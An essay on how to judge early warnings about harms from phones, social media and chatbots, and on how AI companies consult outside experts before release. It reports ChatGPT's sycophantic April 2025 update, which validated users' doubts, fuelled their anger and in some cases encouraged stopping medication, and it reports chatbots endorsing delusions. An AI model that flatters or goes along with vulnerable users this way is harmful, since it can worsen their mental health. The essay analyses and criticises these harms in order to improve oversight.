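In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that gives:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

Like OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, this figure depends on imperfect software and does not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in many weeks.

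Even the number of deaths among users would not show how many deaths ChatGPT had caused. About 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died at the same rate, and the chatbot had no effect on any of them, the expected number would be:

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year

Many of those people would have talked to ChatGPT shortly before they died simply because they used it every week. If the chatbot raised or lowered the rate by 1 percent, there would be 720 more or fewer deaths a year. A list of 33 lawsuits can't show whether it raised or lowered the rate.

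A chatbot's effect on suicide depends on what its users would have done without it. Some would have called a friend or a helpline, some would have searched the web and found something worse, and others would have told nobody. Suppose, using invented figures, that in one year a chatbot caused 50 suicides that would not otherwise have happened and prevented 60 others. The total number of suicides would fall by 10, but 50 families would have good reason to sue, and court records would not show the 60 people who survived. Preventing those 60 suicides would not excuse the 50 deaths if the company could have prevented them with safer replies.

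Character.AI's ban on minors might serve as a natural experiment. Researchers could compare suicide rates among 16- and 17-year-olds with those among people just over 18, before and after the ban. But suicide is rare at these ages, only some teenagers used the service, and those who lost access could move to another chatbot, so even a real effect might be too small to detect. OpenAI could learn more by giving new safeguards to randomly chosen users first and comparing how many people in each group later showed signs of suicidal planning, though the comparison would not measure deaths.

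It is still unclear whether chatbots have increased the number of suicides. A court may find that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in one person's death, and that finding could be correct even if chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause.

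## What the sound warnings had in common

We may not know for years whether chatbots have raised the number of suicides, but companies and governments have to decide now how seriously to take warnings of this. That decision would be easier if sound warnings had looked different from false alarms when people first gave them. Nineteen of the warnings about phones, feeds and chatbots are listed below by date. The list omits the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper because researchers had already documented much of the bias it described.

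| Who | When | Harm | Group at risk | How it would happen | Cases in hand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Weizenbaum (technologist) | 1976 | Attachment and delusion | "Quite normal people" | Users credit a program with understanding | A few ELIZA users | Attachment borne out; delusion still open |
| Road safety researchers and lawmakers | 1990s | Car crashes | Drivers on the phone | Distraction | Simulator results | Borne out |
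| Lennart Hardell's group (clinician) | From 1999 | Brain tumours | Long-term phone users | Radio waves | Patients compared with controls | Not borne out |
| Cass Sunstein (social critic) | 2001 | More extreme views | People who filter their news | Like-minded people reinforce one another | Behaviour of discussion groups | Partly borne out |
| Eli Pariser (social critic) | 2011 | Isolation from opposing views | Users of personalised services | Software hides what they don't click | His own feed, two friends' searches | Not borne out for the typical user |
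| American Academy of Pediatrics (clinicians) | 2011 | Depression | Teenagers who use social media heavily | Barely explained | Mostly news stories | Partly borne out |
| The same academy | 2011 | Distress from online bullying | Teenagers | Bullying moves online | Known cases and research | Borne out |
| Sherry Turkle (social critic) | 2011 | Machines displace friends | Lonely people first | Machines make no demands | Interviews with robot users | Partly borne out |
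| Harry Brandt (clinician) | 2012 | Worse body image | Facebook users | Comparison with other people's photos | Survey of 600 users | Partly borne out |
| Teachers (local experts) | 2012 | Distraction, short attention spans | Pupils | Devices compete with lessons | Their own classes | Partly borne out |
| Activists and researchers in Myanmar (local experts) | 2012–2017 | Incitement and mass violence | Muslims | Organised hatred, hardly any moderation | Hateful posts, a riot | Incitement borne out; part in the killing still open |
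| Tristan Harris (insider) | 2013 | Distraction | Smartphone users | Notifications, unpredictable rewards | Product designs | Partly borne out |
| American Academy of Pediatrics (clinicians) | 2013 | Lost sleep | Children with devices in bedrooms | Light, messages, late use | Experience with televisions | Partly borne out |
| Zeynep Tufekci (social critic), Guillaume Chaslot (technologist) | 2018 | Extremism | YouTube viewers | Ever more extreme recommendations | Their own tests | Not borne out since 2019; earlier still open |
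| Deeptrace (technologists) | 2019 | Fake sexual images | Women | Cheaper tools | Thousands of videos | Borne out |
| OpenAI (technologists), later World Economic Forum experts | 2019–2024 | Mass political deception | Voters | Cheap, convincing fakes | Fake accounts run by people | Not borne out for deepfakes in 2024 |
| DeepMind researchers (technologists) | 2021 | Help for cyberattackers | None named | Models write working code | None | Borne out |
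| Søren Østergaard (clinician) | 2023 | Delusions | People prone to psychosis | Realistic, mysterious chatbots | None | Partly borne out |
| Arthur Evans (for clinicians) | 2025 | Self-harm and violence | Vulnerable users | Chatbots reinforce their thinking | Two lawsuits | Unsafe replies borne out; deaths still open |

Of the nineteen warnings, four were borne out, eight were partly borne out, and four were not borne out. In the other three, one part came true and another is still open.

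### No profession was right throughout

Clinicians made seven of these warnings. They were right about online bullying and wrong about brain tumours, and in most of the other cases they identified a real harm without knowing its size. Technologists foresaw that people would make fake nudes and that cyberattackers would get help, but they also expected fakes to deceive voters on a large scale. Recent data also give little support to Chaslot's account of YouTube.

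None of the four social critics was clearly right, perhaps because all four predicted slow changes in how whole populations think or behave, which researchers can rarely confirm. Local experts have the best record, but they gave only two of the warnings, and one of those is famous because the violence it warned of happened.

Insiders are hard to score because most of them supplied measurements instead of predictions. Haidt and Rausch describe two who left Facebook's parent company with evidence. Frances Haugen released thousands of internal documents in 2021, and Arturo Béjar came forward two years later with a survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users. In that survey, 28 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had seen bullying on the platform in the past week. The harms were already happening by then, so their evidence helped settle whether other people's warnings were right.

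The profession that gives the warning can also change. A psychiatrist promoted the first therapy programs and a computer scientist came to oppose them, but in 2023 a psychiatrist warned about delusions.

### What clinicians see and what they miss

The clinicians drew surprisingly little on their own patients for their warnings. Most relied on questionnaires, surveys, news stories or lawsuits, and Østergaard had no cases at all. His professional knowledge of delusions let him say who was in danger.

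Patients are a poor guide to how common a problem is or how long it lasts. Suppose that 100 people a year develop a compulsion to talk to chatbots. Ninety recover after a month, and ten stay ill for five years. (These figures are invented.) The number who are ill on any given day is the number of new cases a year multiplied by the length of the illness in years:

short illnesses: 90 × 1/12 = 7.5 people

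long illnesses: 10 × 5 = 50 people

Only 10 percent of those who develop the problem have the long illness, but they make up 87 percent of those who are ill on any one day. A psychiatrist who judged by current patients would think that hardly anyone recovers, an error researchers call the clinician's illusion. People with mild problems also often don't seek treatment, which makes the problem look even more severe from inside a clinic. Counting each new patient once corrects for the overrepresentation of long illnesses, but not for the mild cases that never reach the clinic.

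People can easily misread clinicians' opinions, as Meta's own research shows. According to court documents cited by Haidt and Rausch, the company surveyed more than 1,000 psychiatrists, psychologists, therapists and social workers. Of these, 81 percent said social media worsens their patients' anxiety disorders, 78 percent said it worsens depressive disorders, and 85 percent agreed that it can be addictive.

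The 81 percent is a share of clinicians, not of patients. Suppose that social media had made anxiety worse in only one patient in 100, and that each clinician had treated 200 patients:

chance of having treated at least one such patient = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

So if the problem affected only one patient in 100, about as many clinicians could truthfully report it as if it affected half of all patients. Clinicians also read the same newspapers as everyone else, so the answers of 1,000 clinicians are not independent observations. But the survey is still relevant to the narrower claim that social media makes people who are already ill worse, because clinicians can watch that happen in a patient over months and researchers have seldom studied it.

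A newer poll is weaker evidence because it measures worry rather than cases of harm, and because chatbots compete with the people who answered it. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports that the British Psychological Society questioned 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. Seven in ten were somewhat or very concerned about clients using AI for mental health support, and 88 percent raised concerns about the lack of clinical oversight.

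### Five features visible at the time

Five features seem likely to mark a sound warning, though each has exceptions. All five are visible before anyone knows the outcome.

Naming the group at risk makes a warning easier to check, but doesn't make it right. Because Østergaard had named people prone to psychosis, researchers knew to search psychiatric records. Hardell's team was at least as specific, pointing to people who had used phones for more than ten years and even to the side of the head where they held them, but the predicted rise in tumours did not appear. DeepMind's researchers were right about AI-assisted cyberattacks without naming particular victims.

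A mechanism known from earlier cases is a better sign that a warning is sound, though not a reliable one. Distracted drivers crashed before mobile phones existed, and children bullied one another before Facebook. Those who feared mass political deception also had a familiar mechanism, because political groups already ran fake accounts, but they wrongly assumed that a shortage of convincing fakes was limiting the deception. It therefore helps to ask whether the new product removes whatever used to limit the harm. The academy's warning about Facebook depression was partly right even though it offered almost no mechanism.

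Seeing early cases firsthand can mislead. Tufekci saw YouTube recommend extremist videos, and Pariser's friends got different search results, but neither experience was typical. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) gives an older example. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema, and compared their listening to an alcoholic's drinking. Hardly anyone worries about radio now. By contrast, Østergaard had no cases when he warned of delusions, and neither did DeepMind's researchers when they warned of cyberattacks.

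Being testable makes a warning more useful, but not more likely to be true. The warning that deepfakes would deceive voters in 2024 could be tested because it had a date, and it proved wrong. The warning about cyberattacks had no date and came true after about five years. Testable warnings may even have a worse record than vague ones, because people can tell when they are wrong.

The last feature is a company's incentive. Haidt and Rausch quote an internal Meta email that described the overall goal as "total teen time spent", which makes warnings about lost sleep and distraction easier to believe. But YouTube also wanted people to watch for longer, and studies have not found that its recommendations push most viewers towards extremism. AI companies earn nothing when criminals break into a hospital's computers, yet that harm occurred. An incentive may be a better guide to how a company will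 respond to a harm than to whether the harm will occur. Meta, for example, dropped its deactivation study after seeing an unwelcome result.

### Why these cases cannot prove a rule

The warning about phones and driving had all five features. It was specifically about drivers, the danger of distraction was familiar, simulator studies had shown the effect, phone bills could have been used to refute it, and phone companies earned money from calls made in cars. It is reasonable to give a warning with all five features more attention than one with none, but nineteen chosen cases cannot prove that these features predict which warnings will be right.

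Suppose that five warnings have a certain feature and four of them prove right, while five others lack it and two of those prove right. (These figures are invented.) If the feature made no difference, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 26 percent of the time. Someone who tried five unrelated features would probably find one that seemed to work:

chance of at least one such gap by luck = 1 − 0.74⁵ ≈ 78 percent

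The choice of cases is a bigger problem than luck. These warnings are not a random sample, and anyone who scores them today may find the Myanmar activists' reasoning clearer than it seemed to Facebook's staff in 2013. A fair test would collect every warning about a new product published in a given year, score the features of each warning immediately, and later check which ones proved right. Venning came close to this with drug reactions, but nobody has done it for digital technology.

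### Harms that few people foresaw

A list of warnings also leaves out the harms that nobody prominent predicted. The clearest candidate is the sexual extortion of teenage boys for money. NCMEC, the American centre that collects reports of child exploitation, received a "smattering" of reports in 2021 before they surged. From October 2021 to March 2023, federal agencies received more than 13,000 reports involving at least 12,600 victims, most of them boys, and at least 14 suicides, according to NPR Illinois (2024).

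Much of the public worry about teenagers and social media had been about girls. The offenders were also usually abroad, in countries such as Nigeria and the Philippines. An online fraud investigator would have been a better person to ask than a paediatrician or teacher, who would never have met an offender.

An outbreak of tic-like behaviour is a less certain example. From spring 2019, specialists in movement disorders began to see young people who had suddenly developed movements and outbursts resembling those of Tourette syndrome. *Mind the Difference Between Primary Tics and Functional Tic-like Behaviors* (Müller-Vahl and Edwards, 2021) reports that doctors linked the symptoms to popular YouTube and TikTok influencers with similar behaviour, and to the stress of the pandemic. The first cases came before the pandemic, so it can't explain them.

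*Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* (Fremer, Szejko and colleagues, 2022) describes 32 such patients, aged 11 to 53, who were examined in 2021. They had far more complex movements and vocalisations than simple ones, which is unusual in tic disorders. But a study of 32 patients cannot show how many viewers developed symptoms, or how many would have become ill without the videos.

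*A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* describes a precedent from 2011 and 2012, when 18 adolescents and a young adult at a high school in Le Roy, New York, suddenly developed similar symptoms. State health officials called it a mass psychogenic illness, meaning that symptoms had spread through a group without a physical cause, and experts suspected that heavy media coverage had made it worse. A neurologist who remembered Le Roy could have predicted that online video might spread such symptoms much further, and it is very hard to prove that none did.

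Drug dealing may belong on the list too. In an undated presentation quoted by Haidt and Rausch, Snap acknowledged that dealers used Snapchat to reach teenagers "they would never encounter in real life", and that some teenagers had died.

In all three cases the danger came from other people whom users encountered through the product: blackmailers, influencers and dealers. Most of the warnings in the table, by contrast, are about what a product itself does to its user.

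### Do people panic about every new technology?

Orben gives the best reason to distrust warnings in general. She describes a four-stage cycle in which the public becomes alarmed about a new technology and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no theory from the last technology to build on. Before they finish, a newer product attracts attention and the alarm begins again.

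In 1954, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for contributing to many children's maladjustment. His work helped bring about restrictive laws, but adolescent aggression remained a major problem. Wertham and Preston were both clinicians who named children as the group at risk, and both wrote about industries that wanted children to keep coming back.

If people raise the alarm about almost everything, an alarm reveals little about any one product:

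new odds of harm = old odds × (chance of an alarm if harmful / chance of an alarm if harmless)

Suppose that harmful technologies always cause alarm and harmless ones do so 95 percent of the time. An alarm then raises the odds of harm by only about 5 percent. This is a strong argument against general claims, such as that a product is addictive, which people have said of radio, comics, television and video games in turn. It is much weaker against unusual and specific claims, because people do not routinely say that a new medium could contribute to a massacre of a particular minority, or that the company that owns it has only one moderator who can read the local language.

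The history also does not prove that the old fears were false. According to Orben, evidence did not settle them, and society moved on to the next technology. Some children may have slept badly after radio crime dramas, as Preston reported.

American Action Forum's *Lessons from Past Technopanics for Current Social Media Debates* uses the same history to argue against heavy regulation after Haugen's disclosures. It concludes that social media did not cause bullying because 30 percent of students in one study reported being bullied in 2005, before most of them could have used social media much. But a technology can add to an old harm, as phones added to car crashes. The paper's point about selective reporting is stronger. Facebook said Instagram's overall effect on teenage girls was positive for 11 of the 12 issues in its research, while the press concentrated on the harm.

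Orben does not think governments should leave technology companies alone. She and Matias argue that research on digital harms is in a "failing cycle", too slow for society to hold the companies to account, according to the University of Cambridge. Østergaard told Aarhus University that social media had global reach for 20 years before countries began to regulate its effects, and he fears that the same will happen with chatbots.

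### Naming a hazard and forecasting its size

Research on expert forecasts gives another reason for doubt. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. According to the popular summary of his 2005 book, repeated in the Journal of Accountancy, the experts did no better than monkeys throwing darts.

Tetlock rejects that summary. The book found that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past rates, which is unflattering but better than chance. With Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues' *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, he returned to forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Forecasters had estimated which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and, in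 1997, whose borders would change. The researchers scored each forecast as follows:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 compared with 0.092).

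The average score has two parts, calibration and refinement. Calibration measures whether events that forecasters gave a 10 percent chance, for example, happened about 10 percent of the time. Refinement measures how well forecasters separated the countries where the event happened from those where it didn't. The nuclear specialists' advantage was almost entirely in refinement (0.032 against 0.054) rather than calibration (0.002 against 0.003).

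Tetlock and colleagues had also expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers in their own field, because doing so makes their work seem more important. The nuclear specialists overestimated the spread of weapons less than other people did. But the study included only four of them in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and they answered in a hurry.

The record on digital technology fits a similar distinction between identifying a hazard and forecasting its size. The first requires understanding an illness, a product or a place, while the second also requires knowing how many people use the product, how many of those users are vulnerable, and what would have happened to them without it. Almost nobody who gave an early warning knew these things. Østergaard was right about who was in danger from chatbots, but he could not have said even roughly how many patients to expect.

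Sceptics can fairly reply that naming hazards is easy, and that someone who names 50 will sometimes be right. A named hazard is therefore worth investigating, but shouldn't be believed on that basis alone, and it is more useful if it is easy to check. Facebook could have counted its Burmese-speaking reviewers in a minute, and a laboratory can test a chatbot with delusional messages before releasing it, but checking whether phones cause brain tumours took decades.

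Warnings about future AI raise a further difficulty, because the size and timing of the harm depend on how fast the technology improves. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at prediction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers. But on four tests of AI progress, specialists had given the actual results an average chance of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent. A company that discounts a warning about future models because it assumes experts always exaggerate could be underestimating how fast AI will improve.

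## How AI companies consult outside experts, and what would work better

The largest AI companies now consult outside experts, and some do so before a product comes out. The arrangements differ in when the experts get involved, what they see and who publishes their findings. In every case, the company alone decides whether to release the product.

### What the companies do now

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than 50 outside specialists tried to make early versions of it misbehave, a practice called red teaming. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a safety report released with the model, summarises their findings. It lists their fields, which included cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risks, law and healthcare, and notes that taking part did not mean endorsing OpenAI's plans. Many of these specialists knew about crimes or accidents that a model might assist, but fewer would have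 known how talking to it every day affects an ill or lonely person.

OpenAI brought in more clinicians in 2025. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* introduced a Global Physician Network, whose mental health clinicians test ChatGPT's replies and help shape its policies. That October the company reported that clinicians who judged the same replies agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time. That is enough agreement for clinicians to set a useful standard for a chatbot, but they will disagree about many individual replies.

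OpenAI also formed a council of eight experts on well-being, mostly psychologists and other researchers. According to the company's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council advises and asks questions, while OpenAI remains responsible for decisions. Some members had already helped choose which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names all eight members, but by June 2026 OpenAI's announcement listed only six, without explaining why Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford were missing.

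Anthropic lets outsiders see more. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the access as permanent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators are to check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. These tasks do not include stopping a release.

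Amodei's example of an evaluator is METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

| Outside experts | When they take part | What they see | Who publishes the findings |
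|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's testers | Before release | Early versions of the model | OpenAI, in summary |
| OpenAI's physicians | Continuously | ChatGPT's replies, policies | OpenAI, in summary |
| OpenAI's well-being council | Regular meetings | Briefings on products and plans | OpenAI, though one objection reached the press |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Continuously | Much of what employees see | METR, with Anthropic's redactions |
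| Google's outside testers | Before release | The model, but not its inner workings | Google, in summary |

The last row describes Google's technical report on its Gemini 1.5 model (2024), in which independent groups designed their own tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts about an update to ChatGPT, and the company released it anyway. Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published a week later.

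GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of memory, recent data and feedback from users. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores OpenAI uses in training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version of the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's researchers were studying emotional reliance.

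OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, which it calls "vibe checks". These testers are model designers, neither outsiders nor clinicians. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and chose to release the update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) reports that users posted examples online, including some in which the chatbot encouraged people to stop taking their medication. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that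 night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The trial with users could hardly have caught this fault, because people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them. The testers' impression was vague but more informative. Suppose that 5 percent of updates have a serious fault of this kind. Suppose also that users like 80 percent of sound updates and 90 percent of faulty ones, while testers feel uneasy about 10 percent of sound updates and 50 percent of faulty ones. (All these figures are invented.) If users like an update and testers are uneasy about it:

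odds of a fault = (0.05/0.95) × (0.9/0.8) × (0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.30, or a 23 percent chance

A 23 percent chance of a serious fault would be a good reason to hold an update for a week and find out what the testers had noticed, rather than abandon it.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when its metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. But few of the people most at risk may volunteer, and the promise doesn't specify who must act when a tester feels uneasy.

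### When the well-being council objected

In October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that the members unanimously opposed the plan when OpenAI briefed them in January 2026, although the company had already told them it intended to go ahead. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent and minors to get past the age checks, and one said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

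OpenAI could check the concern about minors with its own data. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* also reports that the age-estimation software at one point mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. With about 100 million users under 18 a week, that gives:

0.12 × 100,000,000 = 12,000,000

These are the minors who could have opened the feature, and fewer would actually have used it.

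In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely. Besides the council's advice, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, lists among the reasons that employees objected, models trained on sexual material also described illegal acts, and some investors saw "relatively small upside" for the risk. OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on how sexual chats and emotional attachments affect people. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

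OpenAI overruled its council in January and two months later did roughly what the council had wanted. Outsiders cannot tell how much the advice mattered, partly because they learned of it from a newspaper. It is also impossible to know whether the council's prediction was right, because the product never came out.

### Predictions with dates

A better procedure would make experts' doubts harder to set aside and easier to check. Suppose a company plans to let its chatbot remember what users told it months ago. The example is realistic because OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse for some users, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

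The company describes the feature to about ten clinicians while the design can still change. Each clinician, working alone, writes down who might be harmed, how, by when and what would prove the prediction wrong. One might predict that within six months, users with the memory feature will be at least 20 percent more likely than users without it to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The clinician adds a probability, which the company later scores by the squared-error rule Tetlock used for political forecasts. After several products, the company would know whose warnings deserve the most weight.

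Clinicians will overlook some harms. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026), in *ECHO*, warn that experts can narrow the range of harms that anyone considers, and that laypeople may notice everyday consequences that experts miss. They give people short scenarios and ask which harms could follow, for example for patients or job applicants. Nobody has yet compared these opinions about what is plausible with what later happened to users of such systems. For a chatbot with memory, the company should also ask someone who works with victims of domestic abuse, because a controlling partner who gets into the account could question the chatbot about years of private conversations.

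Past incidents can suggest further predictions. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 recorded AI incidents and picks out the most relevant. Its choices beat those of a simpler system in 86 percent of comparisons. But a language model judged most of these comparisons, and they measured how relevant the incidents seemed, not whether the new products went on to cause similar harm.

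### Long conversations with simulated patients

Once a test version exists, the company can have software play the part of a patient. Most safety tests of this kind grade only one reply or a handful. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and three colleagues, including Østergaard (2026), argue that such tests miss harm that builds up over hundreds of exchanges. They point out that medical schools assess trainees on whole interviews with actors who play patients.

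Some newer tests use longer conversations. Those in Psychosis-bench last 12 turns, and a second AI model scores whether each reply brings the user back to reality (0), goes along with the delusion (1) or amplifies it (2). SIM-VAIL combines five vulnerabilities, such as mania and insecure attachment, with six things a user might want, such as having a belief confirmed, to make 30 scenarios of up to ten turns. In October 2025 OpenAI published a 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable. In December Anthropic published results from a test that apparently ran to 15 turns, but it gave only overall figures, which can't show when replies began to get worse.

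Even 40 turns may be too few. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply once in every 1,000 turns, at random (another invented figure):

chance of seeing one in 12 turns = 1 − 0.999¹² ≈ 1 percent

chance of seeing one in 500 turns = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent

In practice, bad replies probably come in clusters. Once a chatbot has endorsed a delusion, the endorsement stays in the conversation and can influence later replies. A long-term memory could also carry it into the next conversation. The company could test this by running each simulated patient through a series of 60 separate conversations twice, once with the memory on and once with it off. Any consistent difference between the two series would be due to the memory.

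Researchers have shown that such tests can find dangerous replies, but the tests cannot show what those replies do to people. Morrin and colleagues note that two users can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Companies can also spoil a fixed set of test messages by training on it, because the model learns to pass that particular test. Some replies that pass may still do harm. Many chatbots end the conversation when a user mentions suicide, but studies of psychotherapy and crisis lines suggest that an abrupt ending can leave people worse off.

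### A limited release

The company next gives the memory feature to randomly chosen adults who have agreed to take part, while a similar group waits for it. The company watches for the signs the clinicians predicted, such as conversations that last most of the night, or users writing that they have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI's trial in April 2025 had a similar design, but it measured whether people liked the update.

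A large company has enough users to detect even rare signs. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference:

people per group ≈ 16 × (usual rate) / (difference to detect)²

To detect a rise of a fifth in the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, from OpenAI's 0.07 percent a week to 0.084 percent:

16 × 0.0007 / 0.00014² ≈ 570,000

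That is less than one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025, but far more people than an outside researcher could recruit.

The trial needs to last for months because the chatbot's memory starts almost empty and would still hold little about each user after two weeks. Messages also reveal little about sleep or friendships, so the company should ask some participants about them directly. Morrin and colleagues would also ask people how certain they feel about their beliefs after a conversation, whether they would consider evidence against those beliefs, and how strongly they want to continue the conversation.

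A developer's own tests can be a poor guide to how a system performs in use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a widely used hospital program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had done well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67 percent of cases while raising alerts for 18 percent of patients. The paper collects 28 such examples, which show that the problem occurs in several fields but not how often it occurs.

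### Pooling reports of harm

Some harms will appear only after a product is widely used. Dai and colleagues propose that anyone affected by an AI system should be able to report a bad experience, and that someone should pool the reports and commit in advance to act on certain patterns. The United States has long collected such reports about vaccines and aviation near misses. Dai and colleagues know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. Existing databases mostly collect news stories, which can't show how a particular model behaves.

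OpenAI withdrew its April update quickly, partly because the flattery affected almost everyone and people widely shared funny examples of it on social media. A fault that harmed only people with bipolar disorder would get less public attention, so the company might respond more slowly.

Pooled reports become more useful when someone compares them. In an invented example, 40 of 400 reports about the version with memory mention delusions, compared with 30 of 1,000 reports about the old version:

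ratio = (40/400) / (30/1,000) ≈ 3.3

The ratio can be calculated without knowing how many people use each version, but a newspaper story about memory and delusions could raise it overnight. Loke and colleagues found that a similar method worked poorly on drugs chosen at random, so a high ratio should be treated only as a reason to investigate further. Morrin and colleagues also want clinicians to collect cases and patients to donate their conversations, so that researchers can link them to medical records with consent. A health agency would be a better choice to run the system than a company alone, because the company could stop looking, as Meta did after its deactivation trial.

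### A written answer to every objection

Finally, a named manager answers each expert's objection in writing before the release. The manager can disagree, but has to give a reason, say what evidence would change the decision and set a date to review it. The company publishes the exchange within a few months, leaving out anything that would help criminals.

If written answers had been required, a manager at OpenAI would have had to explain in April 2025 why the model felt wrong to the testers. The obvious answer was that the tests had found no problem, but that would have raised the question of whether any test measured sycophancy, and none did. In January 2026 the council would have received a reply to its point about minors that included the error rate. These episodes support requiring written answers, but they don't prove that answers would have changed either decision. Managers may also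 learn to write replies that sound thorough but commit them to nothing, which is why the date for a second look matters.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with controlling technology. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it and it is hard to change. If he is right, companies that consult clinicians before a release do so when the clinicians know least about its effects.

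Saxena, Jung and colleagues (*AI Mismatches*, 2025) agree that ethical problems are very hard to fix once a model exists, and report that attempts to remove bias afterwards can make it worse. They reviewed 774 AI cases, 261 of them harmful, and concluded that some ideas were unsound before anyone wrote code. But they judged the cases after the outcomes were known and left out deliberate misuse, so their approach would not have warned anyone about sexual extortion.

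Chatbots fit Collingridge's description only in part. OpenAI reversed the April update within days, while a car maker could not reverse a change to an engine that quickly. Users' habits are harder to reverse. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users attached to the older model protested, and the company soon brought it back for paying customers. A memory feature would make such habits even harder to reverse, because a user who switched it off after two years would lose a companion that seemed to know them.

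A limited release gives the company some evidence while the product is still easy to change. It doesn't solve the dilemma for harms that take many years to appear, such as the loss of the habit of friendship that Turkle fears. For those, the company could keep a small group of willing users without the memory feature for several years for comparison.

### Delay, lost benefits and false alarms

Each month of testing delays something that might help people. A few months is a modest delay for a memory feature that lasts for years, but a long one for routine updates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and a four-week review of each would have taken 20 weeks. It would make sense to test every update on the simulated patients, which is cheap, and to save the clinicians and the long trial for features that change how people relate to the chatbot. But the April update was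 supposed to be minor, and OpenAI concluded afterwards that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", so a tester who is uneasy about an update should be able to move it into the slower process.

Many warnings will be wrong. Whether a check is still worthwhile depends on a simple comparison. If the check would catch the fault, it pays when:

chance that the warning is right > cost of the check / cost of the harm

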